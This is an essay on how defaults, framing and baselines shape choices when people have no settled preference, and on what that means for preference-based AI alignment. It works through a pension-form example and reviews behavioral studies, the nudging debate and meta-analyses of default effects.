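# Defaults, Framing and Baselines: How AI Acts When People Have No Settled Preference

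## When people have no settled preference

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, the usual view is that a system acting for someone should do what that person wants. But on many questions people have no preference, or form one only when asked, and the system still has to act. What it does may then depend on the default that applies when nobody chooses, the wording of a question, or the baseline from which people count gains and losses.

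Suppose a new employee gives her job paperwork to an AI agent, a program that can log in to her accounts and fill in forms for her. One form sets her pension contribution, the share of each month's pay that goes into a retirement fund. She asks the agent to set the rate but has no view about what it should be. Leaving the box blank doesn't avoid the choice, because a blank box also results in some rate, even if that rate is zero.

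### Preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the dominant approach to alignment "preferentist". Under this approach, an AI system with a single user is aligned if it acts to satisfy that user's preferences as far as possible. The target is based on what people actually prefer, not on an account of what is good for them or good in general. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its answers, works this way. It fits a numerical reward function to those judgments and treats the function as a record of what the raters prefer, even if some of them had no opinion until they were asked.

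The models behind these methods allow for human error. In the most common one, the probability that a person picks option c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where U is her utility function, E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the best option. For any value of β, the model assumes that she already had the utility function U before she chose.

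Part of the appeal of aiming AI at preferences is philosophical. Many people doubt that anything is valuable objectively, that is, independently of what anyone cares about. Someone with that doubt will have trouble telling a machine to promote the good, because on her view there is no such thing. Preferences look safer because if a man would rather live by the sea, that is a fact about his psychology, whether or not living there is worth anything in itself. So a designer who aims the system at preferences seems able to leave first-order value judgments (substantive judgments about what is good, right or important) to the users.

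This only works if the person already has a preference. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) complain that much AI research "quietly assumes" that people have stable preferences and reveal them by choosing. A preference is settled in this sense if the person has ranked the options before anyone asks and keeps that ranking when the same question is asked in an equivalent form.

### Four ways of having no view

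When the employee tells her agent that she has no view, several different things could be true of her.

She may have a preference that the agent doesn't know about. Perhaps she decided years ago to always save as much as an employer would match, but forgot while signing forms. In that case the agent only lacks information, which it can get by asking a better question or looking at what she did in her last job.

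Or she may have no preference to discover. She has never thought about retirement, and nothing she wants or has said bears on the choice between 5% and 8%. People can also lack preferences about things much more immediate than a pension. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the behavioral economists Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which people sometimes had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

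The lack of a settled preference is easy to miss, because people answer questions anyway. Suppose the agent asks whether 6% would suit her and she replies that it sounds about right. If it had asked about 10%, she would have agreed to that instead. Her answer is sincere, and she may well stand by it from then on, but she formed it on the spot from whatever was in front of her. Psychologists call this a constructed preference.

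Finally, she may have thought hard about the matter and still be unable to rank the options. A high rate means more security at seventy, a low one means a bigger apartment while her children are small, and neither seems better to her. If she found them exactly equally good, a $50 bonus for picking the high rate would tip her toward it, but the bonus leaves her as stuck as before. Economists call such preferences incomplete. The usual reward and utility functions cannot represent them, because these functions give every option a number, so any two options must be either ranked or tied.

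The agent can't easily tell these situations apart when the reply is short. If she says "Six is fine," she might have decided that ten years ago or just then.

### Default, frame and baseline

When people have no settled preference, something else can still determine the outcome, such as a default, which is what happens if they specify nothing. In the textbook case, employees are much more likely to take part in a retirement plan when taking part is the default (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018, *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*).

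A frame is one way of presenting a set of options or facts, and changing it can change what someone chooses. If the employee earns $4,000 a month, the form could describe an 8% contribution as $320 saved or, ignoring tax, as a paycheck of $3,680. A baseline is the state of affairs against which a result counts as a gain or a loss. A 5% contribution is a gain if the baseline is saving nothing, but a loss if the baseline is the 8% that her colleagues contribute. The status quo, or how things are now, is often both the default and the baseline, which makes the two easy to confuse. Choice architecture is the arrangement of options, order, wording and defaults within which someone chooses.

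### Evidence that people build preferences when asked

In a classic study, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets with nearly equal expected value (the average payoff over many plays). One pair had a safe bet, with a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, and a long shot, with a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. By any standard theory, people should put a higher price on the bet they prefer. Yet 127 of the students (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had picked the safe bet.

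Could this be carelessness? Careless people should slip in both directions, and these students slipped in one. Some 42.5% of all responses combined a choice of the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot; only 3.1% showed the opposite mismatch. Lichtenstein and Slovic also put the point algebraically. Suppose everyone has one true preference per pair, a fraction p of people truly prefer the safe bet, and people misreport at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Write a for the share who both choose the safe bet and price it higher, d for the share who favor the long shot both times, b for the predicted reversals and c for the opposite ones. The error rates then cancel out, leaving

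p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left side can't exceed 0.25 for any fraction p, but it was 0.295 in the first experiment and also above 0.25 in the other two. Constant error rates around a fixed preference therefore can't produce these data. This is a reason to be cautious about the exponential model above, which also treats inconsistency as noise around one utility function. The students weren't indifferent, either. They rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 on a scale of 1 to 4, and their ratings were just as high when they reversed as when they didn't.

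Real money did not remove the effect. In a third experiment, 14 students went through the bets individually, with long instructions, reminders of their earlier answers and a roulette wheel to play the bets out. Six made the predicted reversal every time they could, and five more did so sometimes. In one excerpted transcript, a student chose the safe bet all three times but priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. The experimenters then tried to persuade the eleven students who had made reversals to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the experimenter described a money pump, in which he would sell the student the long shot at the student's own high price, trade it for the safe bet the student preferred, buy that back at the student's own lower price, and repeat. Two refused to change anything. *Response-Induced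 Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) later reported an extended replication in Las Vegas.

They explain this by saying that pricing and choosing are different mental tasks. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward, usually not enough, while someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. If that is right, neither answer is a distorted report of a "real" ranking the student already had.

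Wording can also shift preferences, as the change of task did. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, gave 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians statistics on two treatments for lung cancer. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reproduces the two versions. In the survival version, 90 of 100 surgery patients survive the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five; for radiation the figures are 100, 77 and 22. The mortality version gives the same facts as deaths: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Radiation was favored by 18% of the 247 respondents who read about survival and 44% of the 336 who read about deaths. Physicians were no less susceptible than patients. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the risk of immediate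 death from 10% to zero seems a larger benefit than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

A frame can also change people's choices by moving the baseline. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) described a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When respondents chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% took the certain option. Other respondents chose between 400 certain deaths and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die, and only 22% took the certain option. The programs are the same in both versions, but the first presents the outcomes as gains from a baseline of 600 deaths, and the second presents them as losses from a baseline of no deaths. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses.

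People in both of those studies looked at facts about the options, but *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested the effect of an irrelevant number. Fifty-five MBA students saw six products, such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, they said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so they had reason to answer seriously. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

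The students' valuations were also "coherent", as the title says. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, whatever their digits, so they could rank the two products even though they had little idea what either was worth. Ariely and colleagues think that a buyer often has a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact figure, say $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine. She would buy the wine at $3 and refuse it at $40, but $25 falls inside the range, so she decides somehow, and that decision becomes a precedent for the next one. This is a fairly concrete account of how someone constructs a preference between options she hadn't ranked. An observer who saw only her later, orderly choices would think they expressed a settled preference.

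The size of the effect is less certain than its fame suggests. In that first experiment, the correlations between digits and offers ran from about 0.32 to 0.52. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies of how such starting numbers, or anchors, affect people's valuations. They found an average correlation of about 0.27, with later studies tending to report weaker effects. Maniadis, Tufano and List reported that they could not replicate the original result, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that the new data agreed with the old.

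### Discovered preferences and reasonable construction

The economist Charles Plott interpreted this kind of evidence differently. His 1996 "discovered preference hypothesis" holds that people have stable preferences but don't start out knowing them. They respond on impulse when a choice is unfamiliar and little is at stake. With practice, feedback and real incentives, their choices settle into a consistent pattern that reflects the preferences they already had. On this view, the mistakes a student makes when pricing a gamble for the first time reveal little about what he wants. Plott knew that such mistakes could persist. In 1979, he and David Grether had tried to eliminate the preference reversals by using real money and tighter controls, but the reversals remained.

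Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant 30-second tone to 132 people, asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50, and then had everyone name a price for repeats. Everyone knew exactly what they were pricing, yet the 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40, and the two did not converge over nine rounds. When other students bid against each other in small markets, the bids within each market converged toward that market's own arbitrary level, which participants could easily have mistaken for the tone's true value.

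Nine rounds in 25 minutes give people far less experience than years of shopping, so Plott may still be right about things people buy every week. His view is unlikely to hold for pensions, because an employee chooses her contribution rate only once or a few times and sees the results decades later. Even if she would eventually discover a true preference through experience, an agent that has to fill in the form today can't use it.

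McKenzie and colleagues accept that people construct preferences but deny that this makes them irrational. No rule of rationality requires a person to have a value for every possible object in advance. The usual test of coherence is static. It requires people to make the same choice from the same options however those options are worded, which assumes that the wording carries no information. Often it does. People tend to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, and to describe a new treatment by its survival rate if it saves more patients than the old one did. A listener who hears "90% survive" and thinks better of the treatment is therefore responding to a real clue. McKenzie and colleagues propose a dynamic test instead, under which a shift in preference is coherent if it matches a reasonable shift in belief. They cite experiments in which blocking the listeners' inferences weakened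 the framing effect, which suggests that those inferences cause part of it.

Defaults give people clues in the same way. People who heard that policymakers had made organ donation the default were more likely to infer that the policymakers thought donating was a good idea. This inference has some basis. In another experiment, people who were willing to donate, or thought that others should, were much more likely to choose the donor default when they imagined setting the policy.

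This account fits the survival and mortality frames, but it explains the effect of social security numbers less easily. Ariely and colleagues tested it by having students price three different noises after hypothetical offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. If the students had treated the offers as information, the order should not have mattered once they had seen all three. But for the last noise, those who began at 10 cents asked for about 45 cents, and those who began at 90 asked for about 63. In the account's favor, Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the product, against 0.21 for explicitly random ones. Information seems to explain much of these effects, but probably not all, though some subjects may suspect that even a random number is there for a reason.

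McKenzie and colleagues grant that cues can mislead, and the pension form shows how. If someone at the company set the default at 8% after looking at what people in the employee's position need, she learns something from the number and is right to be influenced by it. She learns nothing from a default of 3% that merely came with the payroll software, but she can't tell from the form how the default was chosen.

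## The argument that filling a gap brings in a value

Suppose the employee's agent leaves the box at 3%, the figure that came with the payroll software. She has no view about the rate, and nobody at the company thinks 3% is a good one. Even so, a short argument concludes that a value has come in:

1. The agent must do something, and doing nothing is one of its options.
2. The employee's preferences do not rank the options.
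3. So something other than her preferences selects what happens.
4. Whatever selects favors some outcomes over others.
5. So it acts as a first-order value that her preferences did not supply.

If the argument works, designers can't leave every first-order judgment to users by giving an AI system a preference-based target. When a user has no settled preference, the system will act on a value from somewhere else.

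### Testing the steps

Premise 1 is safe if it means only that some rate will apply whatever the agent does. Doing nothing might still deserve special treatment as the cautious choice, but someone would have to argue for that.

Premise 2 needs to be stated more precisely. The employee would object to 0% and to 60%, so the gap may only run from about 4% to 10%. If she is indifferent between 5% and 6%, there is no gap between those two, since either satisfies her equally well. She might also have a preference about how to decide, such as wanting whatever rate her sister has. If her sister has 7%, the agent can enter 7% even though the employee never compared it with other rates. So the premise has to mean that all her preferences, including those about how to decide, leave the rate open. "You pick" does leave it open, because it permits the agent to choose without indicating what to aim for.

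Step 3 then follows, provided the "something" can be anything, including a vendor's old setting, the order of funds in a list, a coin flip, or a quirk of the model's training. Any of these can cause a particular rate to appear in the box without being a reason to choose it.

The word "favors" in premise 4 blurs the difference between a cause and a reason. An agent that always takes the first fund in alphabetical order will send a lot of money to funds whose names begin with A. It favors those funds in that sense, but nobody has to believe they are better.

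The phrase "acts as" in step 5 has a similar problem. For any rule that picks consistently, an observer can construct a ranking that the rule maximizes. If 3% has a utility of 1 and every other rate has a utility of 0, the payroll software maximizes utility perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out the same weakness in attempts to infer utility functions from behavior. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, or may have a utility function that gives a score of 1 only to that exact sequence of purchases. Both functions fit the data, but the second doesn't help explain the purchases. A ranking that an observer can always construct afterward isn't a judgment that anything is good or important.

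### Three meanings of "embeds a value"

People who say that a rule "embeds a value" may mean that it has unequal effects. A 3% rate leaves the employee with more money now and less at seventy than an 8% rate would. The argument does prove that rules have unequal effects, at least when their possible results differ, and this gives designers a reason to check who gains and who loses. But a landslide also has unequal effects without making a value judgment, so unequal effects alone don't show that a rule makes one.

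They may instead mean that the designer chose the rule for the sake of a value. An employer might set 8% because she thinks people should look after their future selves. This is a claim about the rule's history, which the argument can't establish. It is false in the example, since the 3% was there for no particular reason. Finding out why a real default was chosen would require asking the people who set it or reading their records.

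Or they may mean that only a value could justify the rule. Suppose the employee, now seventy, asks why her rate was 3%. "The software came that way" explains the rate but doesn't justify it. "You needed the cash while your children were small" would justify it by putting present needs above later ones. That priority can't come from her own preferences, because by premise 2 they didn't rank the options. So if someone owes her a reason for 3% over 8%, the reason has to appeal to a value from outside her preferences.

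The five steps don't prove that anyone owes her such a reason. A shopper who takes one of two identical cans of soup doesn't need to justify the choice, and perhaps an agent doesn't need to justify picking among rates that its user can't rank. That is harder to accept when the choice affects decades of someone's life. "Any of these rates is acceptable" is also a normative judgment, though a much weaker one than "security matters more than a bigger apartment". The argument therefore establishes unequal effects but not a designer's motive. It establishes the need for a justifying value only if we add the premise that whoever chooses for another person must be able to defend that choice over the alternatives.

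### The claim that choice architecture is unavoidable

An earlier version of this argument appears in the debate about nudges, which are changes to how choices are set up that steer people without removing any options. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) imagined the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. She could arrange it to make them better off, at random, or to make them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein admitted that the first option is paternalistic, but asked who would recommend either of the others. Similarly, an employer with a pension plan must decide what happens to employees who return no form. No law of nature sets their contribution rate at 0%, so leaving them out is as much a decision as enrolling them.

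The employer also can't avoid this problem by doing whatever her staff would choose. If their choices depend on the starting point, she can't use them to select it. In a longer article the same year, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) made the link to missing preferences explicit. They argued that because preferences are often unclear and ill-formed, defaults and framing will influence people's choices, and some form of paternalism is inevitable.

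Their conclusion goes further than this reasoning supports. *Libertarian Paternalism* defines a policy as paternalistic if someone selects it with the goal of making the affected people better off. Two pages later, it calls paternalism "in the form of effects on individual choices" often unavoidable, which leaves out the motive that the definition requires. An employer who leaves people out of the plan to reduce paperwork affects their savings without trying to make them better off.

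Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, argue that defenders of nudging conflate several claims. Paternalism is avoidable, because a cafeteria director could simply maximize profit. Nudging is avoidable too, because a nudge must be easy to resist, and she could put the desserts somewhere so inconvenient that customers could no longer easily resist the influence. Surroundings inevitably influence choices, but critics of nudging never denied that. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replied to critics that people always exercise their agency within some choice architecture. That claim is safe if "choice architecture" includes surroundings that nobody designed.

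### Unavoidable influence and deliberate steering

The best-known critics, Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, published their objection in 2010, and *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins 2018) quotes it at length. Hausman and Welch think it matters whether someone influences a choice on purpose, though they grant that framing and inertia shape people's choices with or without a nudge, and that such shaping must be permissible when nobody can avoid it. An employer who starts a voluntary retirement plan gives her staff a new option. But if she sets a default to exploit their inertia, she pushes them toward an option by something other than rational persuasion, and so reduces their control over their own deliberation. She has imposed her will on theirs, even if they would have been just as biased without her.

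Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, doubts that merely giving people information is ever neutral. She retells a case from the lawyer William Simon, who was defending a housekeeper charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. The housekeeper had to decide whether to accept a plea deal. Simon listed the deal's advantages, then its disadvantages, and ended by remarking that it wouldn't be "total justice". She was ready to refuse it. A more experienced colleague then gave her the same considerations in a different order, with slightly more detail about the remote possibility of jail and without the closing remark, and she took the deal. An agent that explains contribution rates to the employee will also have to put something last. Hausman and Welch had already written that even if every attempt at persuasion shapes choices a little, offering someone facts has a very different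 aim from exploiting her inattention.

Ivanković and Moles think this difference shrinks once the person in charge knows what will happen. In their example, Carolyn, a cafeteria manager, can predict what customers will take under any arrangement, including the one she inherits. When a customer accuses her of manipulating him, she replies that she had to pick some arrangement and would have known the effects of any of them. His protest gets her fired, and the remaining staff accidentally put up a nearly identical display. Her successor, James, who knows as much as she did, sees it and happily leaves it alone. It's hard to see why the customer should have a complaint against Carolyn but not James. The customer does have a complaint against "Naïve Bill", who has learned a single trick and could have chosen not to try it.

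Knowledge of this kind doesn't require great expertise. A prison warden who has only two colors of paint, one known to calm inmates and one known to rouse them, is in Carolyn's position. So is an agent that can calculate the employee's income at seventy under both 3% and 8%. The agent has more direct control than Carolyn, because it fills in the box itself, while her customers still choose their own lunch. The employee asked it to do this, which answers much of the worry about the agent imposing its will on the employee, but the request doesn't specify which rate to enter.

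This supports the premise missing from the five-step argument. Ivanković and Moles hold that people who can predict the effects of every available arrangement must answer for the one they pick, and that having left things untouched doesn't count in its favor. Their argument is not conclusive, because it assumes that foreseeing an effect is morally close to intending it, and the psychological experiments they cite found this pattern in people's judgments of harms but usually not of benefits. The argument also shows at most that a knowledgeable chooser needs a reason, and leaves open what that reason should be and which arrangement is best.

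### The inner rational agent

One possible reason would still rest on the employee's own preferences. Perhaps she does prefer a particular rate, and only seems to have no view because she is busy, confused or short of willpower. If so, premise 2 is false, and the agent's job is to work out which rate she prefers. Thaler and Sunstein allow for this possibility when they describe inferior choices as ones people would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower.

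Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach depends on a strange picture of people, in which each person contains a perfectly rational agent trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. The planner tries to see through the shell. But nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons, or why its reasoning should produce a complete ranking of options.

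In one thought experiment, Joe is an ordinary man who picks cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on the counter. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, except that he has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He would choose the same thing wherever the cake stood only if his reasoning determined how much health is worth how much enjoyment, and no known principle of rational choice guarantees that. If his reasoning doesn't settle this, he still feels Joe's pull toward whatever is in front, and he makes no error by following it. If rationality required a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to fill in the missing parts with preferences that his reasons don't justify. A planner would have no grounds for attributing those preferences to Joe,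 because SuperReasoner invented them.

Better information can close some gaps. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity has probably made a mistake, because it's fairly uncontroversial that consumers prefer to pay less. An agent can assume the same when choosing between two pension funds with the same holdings but different fees. The choice between 3% and 8% is different because each rate gives the employee more of something she cares about.

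Hausman disputed part of this critique in 2016 but later accepted that it applied to Thaler and Sunstein. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he writes that economists who tidy up context-dependent preferences are "inventing a preference ordering where none exists." He also sees a problem with Thaler and Sunstein's promise to make people better off "as judged by themselves". If a nudge shapes people's preferences, they may be equally content whichever way they are nudged, so their contentment can't show which way was better.

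He still supports some nudges, based on rules of thumb about what is good for most people. To justify putting fruit at the front, he needs only three: fruit is a healthier dessert than chocolate mousse, it is good to be healthier, and mousse has no other generally important benefit over fruit. He calls these uncontroversial, but many people would dispute the last one and say that mousse tastes better and that this is important. Still, stating his premises openly helps, because readers can then argue with them. Even a defender of nudging has concluded that it needs substantive premises about what is good for people, as we would expect from the five-step argument when a planner has to give reasons.

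### The anti-realist's reply

A moral anti-realist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes, can agree that something has to fill the gap. On her view, an attitude can fill it, such as an employer's wish that staff retire comfortably or a designer's liking for caution. No objective value has to exist for the machine to discover.

She is right about that, but the argument requires only first-order judgments, not objective values. Whether those judgments describe facts or express attitudes is a separate question. An anti-realist can care about saving as much as anyone and build an agent that acts accordingly.

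Her reply also concedes something about the target. Write x ≻ y when the employee prefers x to y. Her preferences leave the agent with the set of available options that no other option beats,

M = {x : there is no available y with y ≻ x}.

The agent enters the rate in M if there is only one. But if M contains every rate from 4% to 10%, and the user isn't indifferent among them, the agent needs a second rule to choose one. On the anti-realist's account, that rule expresses the attitude of an employer, a designer or a regulator. The agent's aim then consists of ≻ and the second rule, and only ≻ comes from the user. So the designer makes the first-order judgments within M after all, or gets them from someone else.

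The anti-realist could include everybody's preferences and, for instance, go with what most employees choose. But then someone has to decide whose preferences count and how much, and the employee's own preferences don't settle that either. How serious this concession is depends on the size of M, and a designer who only chooses between 5% and 6% decides very little for the employee.

Anti-realism may also make the gaps harder to close. If there were an objectively best contribution rate, better information might lead the employee to it, and it would make sense to treat her considered view as waiting to be found. Infante and colleagues observe that the preferences a planner hopes to recover are supposed to be subjective. If so, they can't inherit completeness from some complete ranking out in the world. Someone who thinks that value comes from people's attitudes has little reason to expect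 a hidden answer where the attitude is missing. (A realist may be no better off if goods like security and living space have no common measure.)

### Preferences built from values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to preference-based targets even where people do have preferences. They point out that a preference only orders two options, with no information about why one ranks higher. People construct these orderings from reasons and from richer concepts such as health, beauty or helpfulness. They suggest modeling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each concept that matters to her, then weighs those evaluations against each other as far as she can, and finally acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but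 no political freedom. She can judge each option clearly on both counts and still have no overall ranking.

Preferences aren't a bad target just because people construct them. A jury constructs its verdict from evidence and argument, and courts still enforce it. The stronger part of the case is that the process sometimes yields no ranking, or yields different rankings in different contexts. A system that has learned only the rankings then has no basis for determining which of the employee's reasons would apply to a choice she has never faced. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that learning a reward function can still be suitable for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

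An agent that aimed at her values instead, and knew why she cares about security and space, could rule out more rates and explain the remaining ones better. But it would reach the same impasse, because her values don't rank the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aiming at the normative standards that suit a system's social role, such as the role of an assistant. They argue that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards.

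A defender of preferences could answer that such an agreement only records people's preferences about how assistants should behave. That may be true, but many people hold those preferences, which concern a role, and they can bind an agent even when its user has no preference about the matter. If the agreed standard required pension agents to protect users from poverty in old age, the employee's agent might enter 8%. The employee could then dispute the standard, even though she never had a view about the rate.

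## What default options do to people's choices, and what that shows about their preferences

If the employee had handled the pension form herself, she would quite likely have kept the rate already in the box. Many people stay with defaults, even when the choice concerns their savings or organ donation. Her form would look the same whether she liked the rate, found changing it a nuisance, or never noticed the box, so keeping a default doesn't show that someone prefers it.

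### Why people stay

Changing a default takes effort. The employee would have to find the form, read about the plan and decide which rate she wants, which can take much longer than typing a number. Staying is sensible if she expects to gain little from a change. It is less sensible if she has present bias, a tendency to weigh immediate burdens too heavily against later benefits. She may then put off an hour of paperwork for years, even though it would be worth thousands of dollars to her.

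Some people never consider whether changing the default is worth the effort. A new employee who signs a dozen forms on her first morning may not realize that one of them sets her savings rate, so she keeps the default rate without comparing it to any other.

Others notice the default and take it as advice, as people did in McKenzie and colleagues' organ donation experiments. The effect depends on who seems to be giving the advice. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

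A default can also become the baseline from which people count losses. Suppose the employee, who earns $4,000 a month, values $200 in her retirement fund about as much as $200 in her paycheck, but feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain. If the default is 3%, moving to 8% means losing $200 of pay, which feels like $400, to gain $200 in savings. If the default is 8%, moving to 3% means losing savings to gain pay, and the loss again feels twice as large as the gain, so she keeps whichever default she is given. The label alone may produce some of this effect, since Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel found in 2010 that arbitrarily calling a policy the status quo made it more attractive.

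### How much defaults change choices

The most famous evidence is Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's 2003 comparison of European countries. In some, people become organ donors only if they sign up, while in others the law presumes consent unless they object. Registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher under presumed consent, as Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) report in *The effectiveness of nudging*. Adding one word to a form can change the default, from "check here if you want to be a donor" to "check here if you don't want to be a donor".

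The default may not explain the whole gap, because countries differ in many ways besides their donation laws. Someone who has never thought about donation counts as a donor in an opt-out country and a non-donor in an opt-in country, even if her opinions are the same in both. The comparison is good evidence that a large share of people don't register a choice, but it is weak evidence of what they would want if they thought about it.

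In the classic study of pension defaults, from 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea compared employees of a large American company hired before and after it began automatically enrolling new staff in its retirement plan. Employees could leave the plan at any time. Jachimowicz and colleagues summarize the study as finding that employees were 50% more likely to take part when enrollment was the default.

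Part of this effect comes from people joining earlier than they otherwise would. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* graphs participation among workers hired before automatic enrollment began at a default rate of 3%. About 25% were in the plan after one month, 55% after two, and 80% by the twentieth month. Many of the people whom a default enrolls on their first day would therefore have joined on their own within two years.

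Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 data sets, with 73,675 participants, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. The average effect was d = 0.68, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points. But the effects varied widely. They were clearly positive in 46 data sets, statistically indistinguishable from zero in ten, and significantly negative in two. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices, possibly because people hold firmer views about the environment, though Jachimowicz and colleagues call this speculation.

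To work out which mechanisms were responsible for these effects, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design suggested a recommendation, made the default feel like the status quo, or made it easier to stay than to leave. Designs that suggested a recommendation or a status quo had larger effects, while ease made no detectable difference. Effort may still matter, because opting out was rarely hard in these experiments and governments can make it very hard. Chile, for example, once required people who didn't want to be organ donors to provide a notarized statement instead of ticking a checkbox. The ratings were also outsiders' guesses about what participants had in mind, and the status quo result weakened under a different statistical method.

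### Publication bias

Studies in which an intervention worked are easier to publish, so an average of published studies can exaggerate the effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for gaps in the pattern of results and concluded that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. They warn that such tests can mislead when results vary as much as these do.

Mertens and colleagues collected more than 450 effects of all kinds of nudges and found an average effect size of d = 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults alone was 0.62. They found signs of publication bias and calculated that correcting for moderate bias would lower the overall average by about a quarter, while correcting for severe bias would lower it to almost nothing.

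Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought that this bias was severe. They averaged over several statistical models of it, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better, and obtained an overall effect of 0.04. Their title is stronger than their result for defaults. They analyzed defaults only as part of a "structure" category, which also included techniques such as changing the range of options. The corrected effect for that category was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the data did not clearly support either an effect or no effect. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the figure rose to 0.23, with weak evidence that the effect was real.

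The correction is open to dispute. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published effects are positive, and that the models behind the near-zero averages assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If such a curve is centered near zero, there must be about as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, so the models imply that many harmful results went unpublished. But those harmful nudges may never have existed. The published data would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Using a method that doesn't assume a bell curve, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 among the positive results, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. That figure can't replace the overall average because it leaves out nudges that backfired, but it is evidence against the idea that the successes were mostly flukes.

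It may be a mistake to average such different things, as the blog Data Colada argued about the same review. A cafeteria that serves bigger portions has little in common with an employer who enrolls staff in a pension. A more recent analysis, which pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses covering over 1,600 studies, has the same problem. Its average was also indistinguishable from zero after correction, according to Stehlík (2025) in *Signal vs. Noise*, but it was again an average for nudges in general.

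Estimates for defaults have stayed fairly high. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) gives an average of 0.58 from 14 effects, with a wide range from 0.17 to 1.00. These reviews probably share some studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and a fair correction for defaults alone might well lower the average. Company records provide stronger evidence of default effects, because researchers can use them to follow thousands of employees whose plan changed on a known date.

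### Smaller effects over a working life

Those records also show how much of the effect lasts. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic escalation (a contribution rate that rises over time unless the employee objects), or both. The new policies covered only people hired after a set date, so Choi and colleagues could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

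Extrapolating from employees' first year and assuming that 85% accepted escalation, as early research suggested, would have led to an estimate that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. The full estimate was 0.6%. For someone earning $40,000, that is $240 a year instead of $1,040.

Much of the difference arises because the comparison group, employees without automatic enrollment, raised their own contributions faster and closed part of the gap. Many employees also opted out of escalation. In a larger set of 21 plans, only 43% accepted the first scheduled increase and 29% the third. People also change jobs often, and those who leave early may lose part of what their employer paid in. On average, departing employees cash out 42% of the money in these accounts.

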